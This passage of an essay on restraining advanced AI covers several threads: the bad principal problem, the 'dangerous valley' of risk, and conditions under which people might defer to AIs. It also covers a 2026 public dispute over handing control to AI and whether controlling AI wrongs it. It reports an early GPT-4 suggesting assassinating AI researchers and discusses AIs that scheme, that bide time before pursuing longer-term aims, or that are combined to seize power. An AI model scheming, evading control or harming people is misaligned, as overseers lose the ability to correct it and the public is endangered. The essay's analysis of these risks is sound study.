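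Byrnes's objection assumes, among other things, that dangerous AI needs little computing power and that one reckless system can defeat many careful ones. Some useful defence looks like ordinary work. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes how AI systems found critical flaws in internet infrastructure that October, and how people disclosed them as part of an urgent effort to make software safer. A cautious AI could find and report flaws without taking over any computers. It is much harder to say whether enough of this work would stop a superintelligent attacker.

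One way to make restrained AI matter more is to use it for safety research, which Carlsmith calls "AI for AI safety". People would control an AI's motives and options well enough to use its work safely, and would use much of that work to make the next generation safe. OpenAI gives a similar reason for automating research. METR's result is discouraging for this plan because designing evaluations is itself safety research. Cautious AI could still help by repeating experiments, fixing code and searching for mistakes, as long as people choose the problems and judge the conclusions.

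Developers could also agree to build only restrained systems, which would remove much of the disadvantage Dai describes, but compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can verify that a model's aims are short-sighted, particularly if the model might be waiting for a better moment to pursue longer-term aims. If dangerous AI needs as little computing power as Byrnes expects, counting chips won't work either, and he thinks a treaty would come too late in his scenario.

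A third possibility is that restraint only has to last until people have something better. They could ask a corrigible AI to write a guide to building an AI with good values of its own, then follow the guide with its help. Suppose the careful developer starts six months ahead of its nearest rival, and restraint slows its progress to 80% of the rival's speed. The rival catches up after 30 months, because 6 + 0.8 × 30 = 30. At half the rival's speed, the lead lasts 12 months. A one-month lead lasts only five months at 80% speed and two months at half speed. Temporary restraint could therefore be realistic for a developer with a good lead and a modest slowdown, but only if the developer knows what it wants to finish in that time.

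### Bad principals

An AI that accepts correction from its principal will also accept bad instructions, unless something else stops it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem, and defines alignment as acting the way the developer intends. If an AI is aligned to a totalitarian government, better alignment makes mass surveillance more effective. It also makes the AI less likely to cause an accident that would harm the government, so the government has less reason to hold back.

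The problem is different when the principal isn't the user. If a chatbot is loyal to a company that doesn't want it to help build weapons, better alignment makes it more likely to refuse a terrorist. Guest and colleagues mention an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leading AI researchers and named some.

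Harms's plan is especially vulnerable to this problem. As Wiblin points out, an AI that only defers wouldn't even have the goal of being harmless, so nearly all the protection for everyone else has to come from the choice of principal.

Caution doesn't solve this either, because the mentor of Cohen and Hutter's agent might work for a dictator. A developer with bad intentions could also lower β or remove the restraint altogether.

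Guest and colleagues therefore rely mainly on keeping powerful AI away from malicious people. Governments could license developers and control access to large computing clusters. Companies could protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. In 2023, removing most of a language model's safety features this way cost only a few hundred dollars. Developers keep more control when they let people use a model over the internet without giving them the weights.

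These measures would do little about a bad government or developer that already has the AI. They could even make such a principal more powerful by leaving it with fewer competitors, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge that limits on computing raise concerns about concentrated power. Dividing authority might help more. If an AI needed several independent bodies to agree before it took a drastic action, one bad principal couldn't order that action alone, but the requirement would also slow the AI down in an emergency.

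### The dangerous valley

Restraint can increase the danger even if everyone has good intentions. A developer won't release an AI that seems likely to ruin the company. If better safeguards reduce that risk, releasing the AI may become worthwhile for the company but remain a terrible gamble for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this range of risk the dangerous valley.

Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by releasing an AI and would lose $20 billion in a catastrophe. The company gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. Society as a whole would gain $30 billion from the release but lose $3 trillion in a catastrophe, so it gains on average only if the chance is below 1%.

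| Chance of catastrophe | Company's average result | Society's average result if released | Does the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −$2 billion | −$1,770 billion | No |
| 10% | +$8 billion | −$270 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | +$9.9 billion | +$15 billion | Yes |

If researchers reduce the risk from 60% to 10%, they make the AI six times safer, but society now expects to lose $270 billion that it wouldn't have lost otherwise. The problem disappears if they get the risk below 1%. It is also much less serious if the company would have released the AI at 60% anyway, as a reckless or badly informed company might, because then every reduction helps.

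Governments could require a licence, so that a regulator that cares about the $3 trillion makes the final decision. Guest and colleagues also suggest a "windfall clause", under which companies give away profits above a very high level. If this reduced the company's gain from $10 billion to $1 billion, the company would release the AI only when the risk was below 5%. The valley would be narrower but would still run from 1% to 5%.

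People may also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues warn that safeguards that work on current systems can create a false sense of security about later ones. In 2023, Microsoft released a blatantly misaligned chatbot, apparently because the company hadn't used methods that already existed. Guest and colleagues think this may have been good, because the failure did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. A conservative design that works until its agent is capable enough to get around it could instead leave people less aware of the problem and lead to a more harmful failure.

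### Keeping the future open

Restraint could also prevent any one set of values from dominating the future. If AIs shared their principals' goals perfectly and pursued them on an unlimited scale, the most ambitious AI would have the best chance of gaining control, and its principal's values might then last forever. AIs with limited aims, such as curing a particular cancer, would gain little from taking over the world, even if those aims matched their principals' goals less perfectly. Different groups could then keep arguing about how to live and changing their minds. The economist Robin Hanson has asked whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to make their descendants more like themselves.

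The possibility that a dictator could control an AI is a reason to limit its ambition, which is different from making it obedient. A perfectly obedient AI could help him make his values permanent, more reliably than an AI with some values of its own. An AI that works only on bounded tasks would be less useful to him, at least if he couldn't combine the tasks into something larger.

Unfortunately, someone could probably combine AIs that each have a bounded task to pursue an unbounded goal. He could ask one AI to write a detailed plan for gaining as much power as possible and ask another to carry out each step. Similarly, people could turn Bengio's goalless predictor into an agent by asking it what to do next. To prevent this, designers would have to limit the plans an AI will write or take part in, which would require a way to recognise a plan for seizing power.

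Limited AIs would also have to stop any unlimited AI that someone built. They might be able to do this together, but it would presumably take more of them than if their aims were unlimited. The case for an open future therefore depends on the same agreements between developers as the overall case for restraint.

### When people could hand over

If restraint is a temporary stage, people need some idea of when to end it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers what it would take to let AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that deferring in a hurry is hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better, though deferring may still be the best choice left if people can't get that time.

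The AIs would have to meet several conditions:

- They aren't scheming, which means secretly working against the people who rely on them.
- They do good work on confusing, open-ended problems, even when nobody can check the answer.
- They have good enough judgement to decide when to make AI more capable and when to work on safety instead.
- They remain corrigible to some group of people, who keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

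Redwood Research would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable AIs are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. People could also defer only partially at first, for example by trusting the AIs with technical work while still making the strategic decisions themselves.

The hope is that the AIs would then make later deference safer. This resembles Christiano's basin of corrigibility, except that the AIs would also need to make their successors wiser and more competent. Redwood Research's post puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks, given a good start, at perhaps more than 90%, even with a lead of only about a month. AIs as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as those experts, so each copy could do two and a half years of thinking in that month.

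That estimate assumes the hardest part has already gone well. The post mostly sets aside the problem of scheming and acknowledges that it isn't clear exactly what safe deference would require. METR's results also suggest that current models are weakest at the work these AIs would have to do without supervision. A company that checked these conditions today would have little reason to hand over control.

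### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether humans should hand control to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning over "life-critical" decisions to AI, but also his view that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

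Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a handover of society to AI. Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". In reply, Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

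Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to keep supervising AI that builds more advanced AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

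Outside observers disagree about how to read Amodei's reply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

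Amodei's distinction is clear for a self-driving car and for an AI president, but many cases fall in between. In the city council example, the AI takes over one service at a time, each of which might look like a task, and nobody ever votes to be governed by AI. A limit on individual tasks wouldn't prevent this, so people would also have to keep track of how many decisions they could still make for themselves.

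Some people expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in the lecture behind his essay that the industry's "silent consensus" is that AI will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball wants people to reject that idea. An AI developer told Teslo (*Handing over humanity*, 2026) that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence.

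Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion, but he sees one alternative, which is not to build superintelligent AI. He thinks every other plan for keeping people in control is worse or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI monitoring to keep people in charge and well-behaved AIs ahead of dangerous ones. Even this would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. The claim that a handover is inevitable is therefore mostly a claim that developers can't agree to slow down, and it leaves largely open whether control-preserving designs would work if they did.

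### Would it wrong the AI?

Keeping AI under control could also be unfair to the AI. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. An AI has moral status if how people treat it matters for its own sake. If Bales is right, the AIs' willingness doesn't excuse the designers, who chose what the AIs would want. Other philosophers have objected that the practice would be slavery or a kind of manipulation, while Steve Petersen has defended it.

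The objection applies most directly to an AI that wants only to defer. Harms says the relationship he describes would be unhealthy between humans, and suggests imagining his example as a tool without an ego. That is reasonable if the AI really is such a tool, but training an AI to have no wishes of its own wouldn't prove that it has no moral status.

One answer is that outcome-pursuing AI doesn't avoid the problem. Its designers would also choose what it wanted, and an AI made to care only about human happiness might be as much a servant as one made to obey. Control-preserving AI can also have some autonomy. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs and letting them spend the money, and Anthropic lets Claude object to instructions and refuse to take part.

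A better answer may be that people can sometimes justify restricting someone who might be dangerous before they can tell whether the danger is real, as they do with quarantine. Quarantine is acceptable only while the risk is serious and the tests are poor, so this argument would oblige people to develop better tests and to give AIs more freedom as they passed them. Quarantine also limits what people can do without changing what they want. If the comparison holds, it supports external limits such as BoMAI's sealed room more than training an AI to enjoy being controlled. But external limits, which may be the fairest form of restraint, are likely to fail first as AI becomes more capable.
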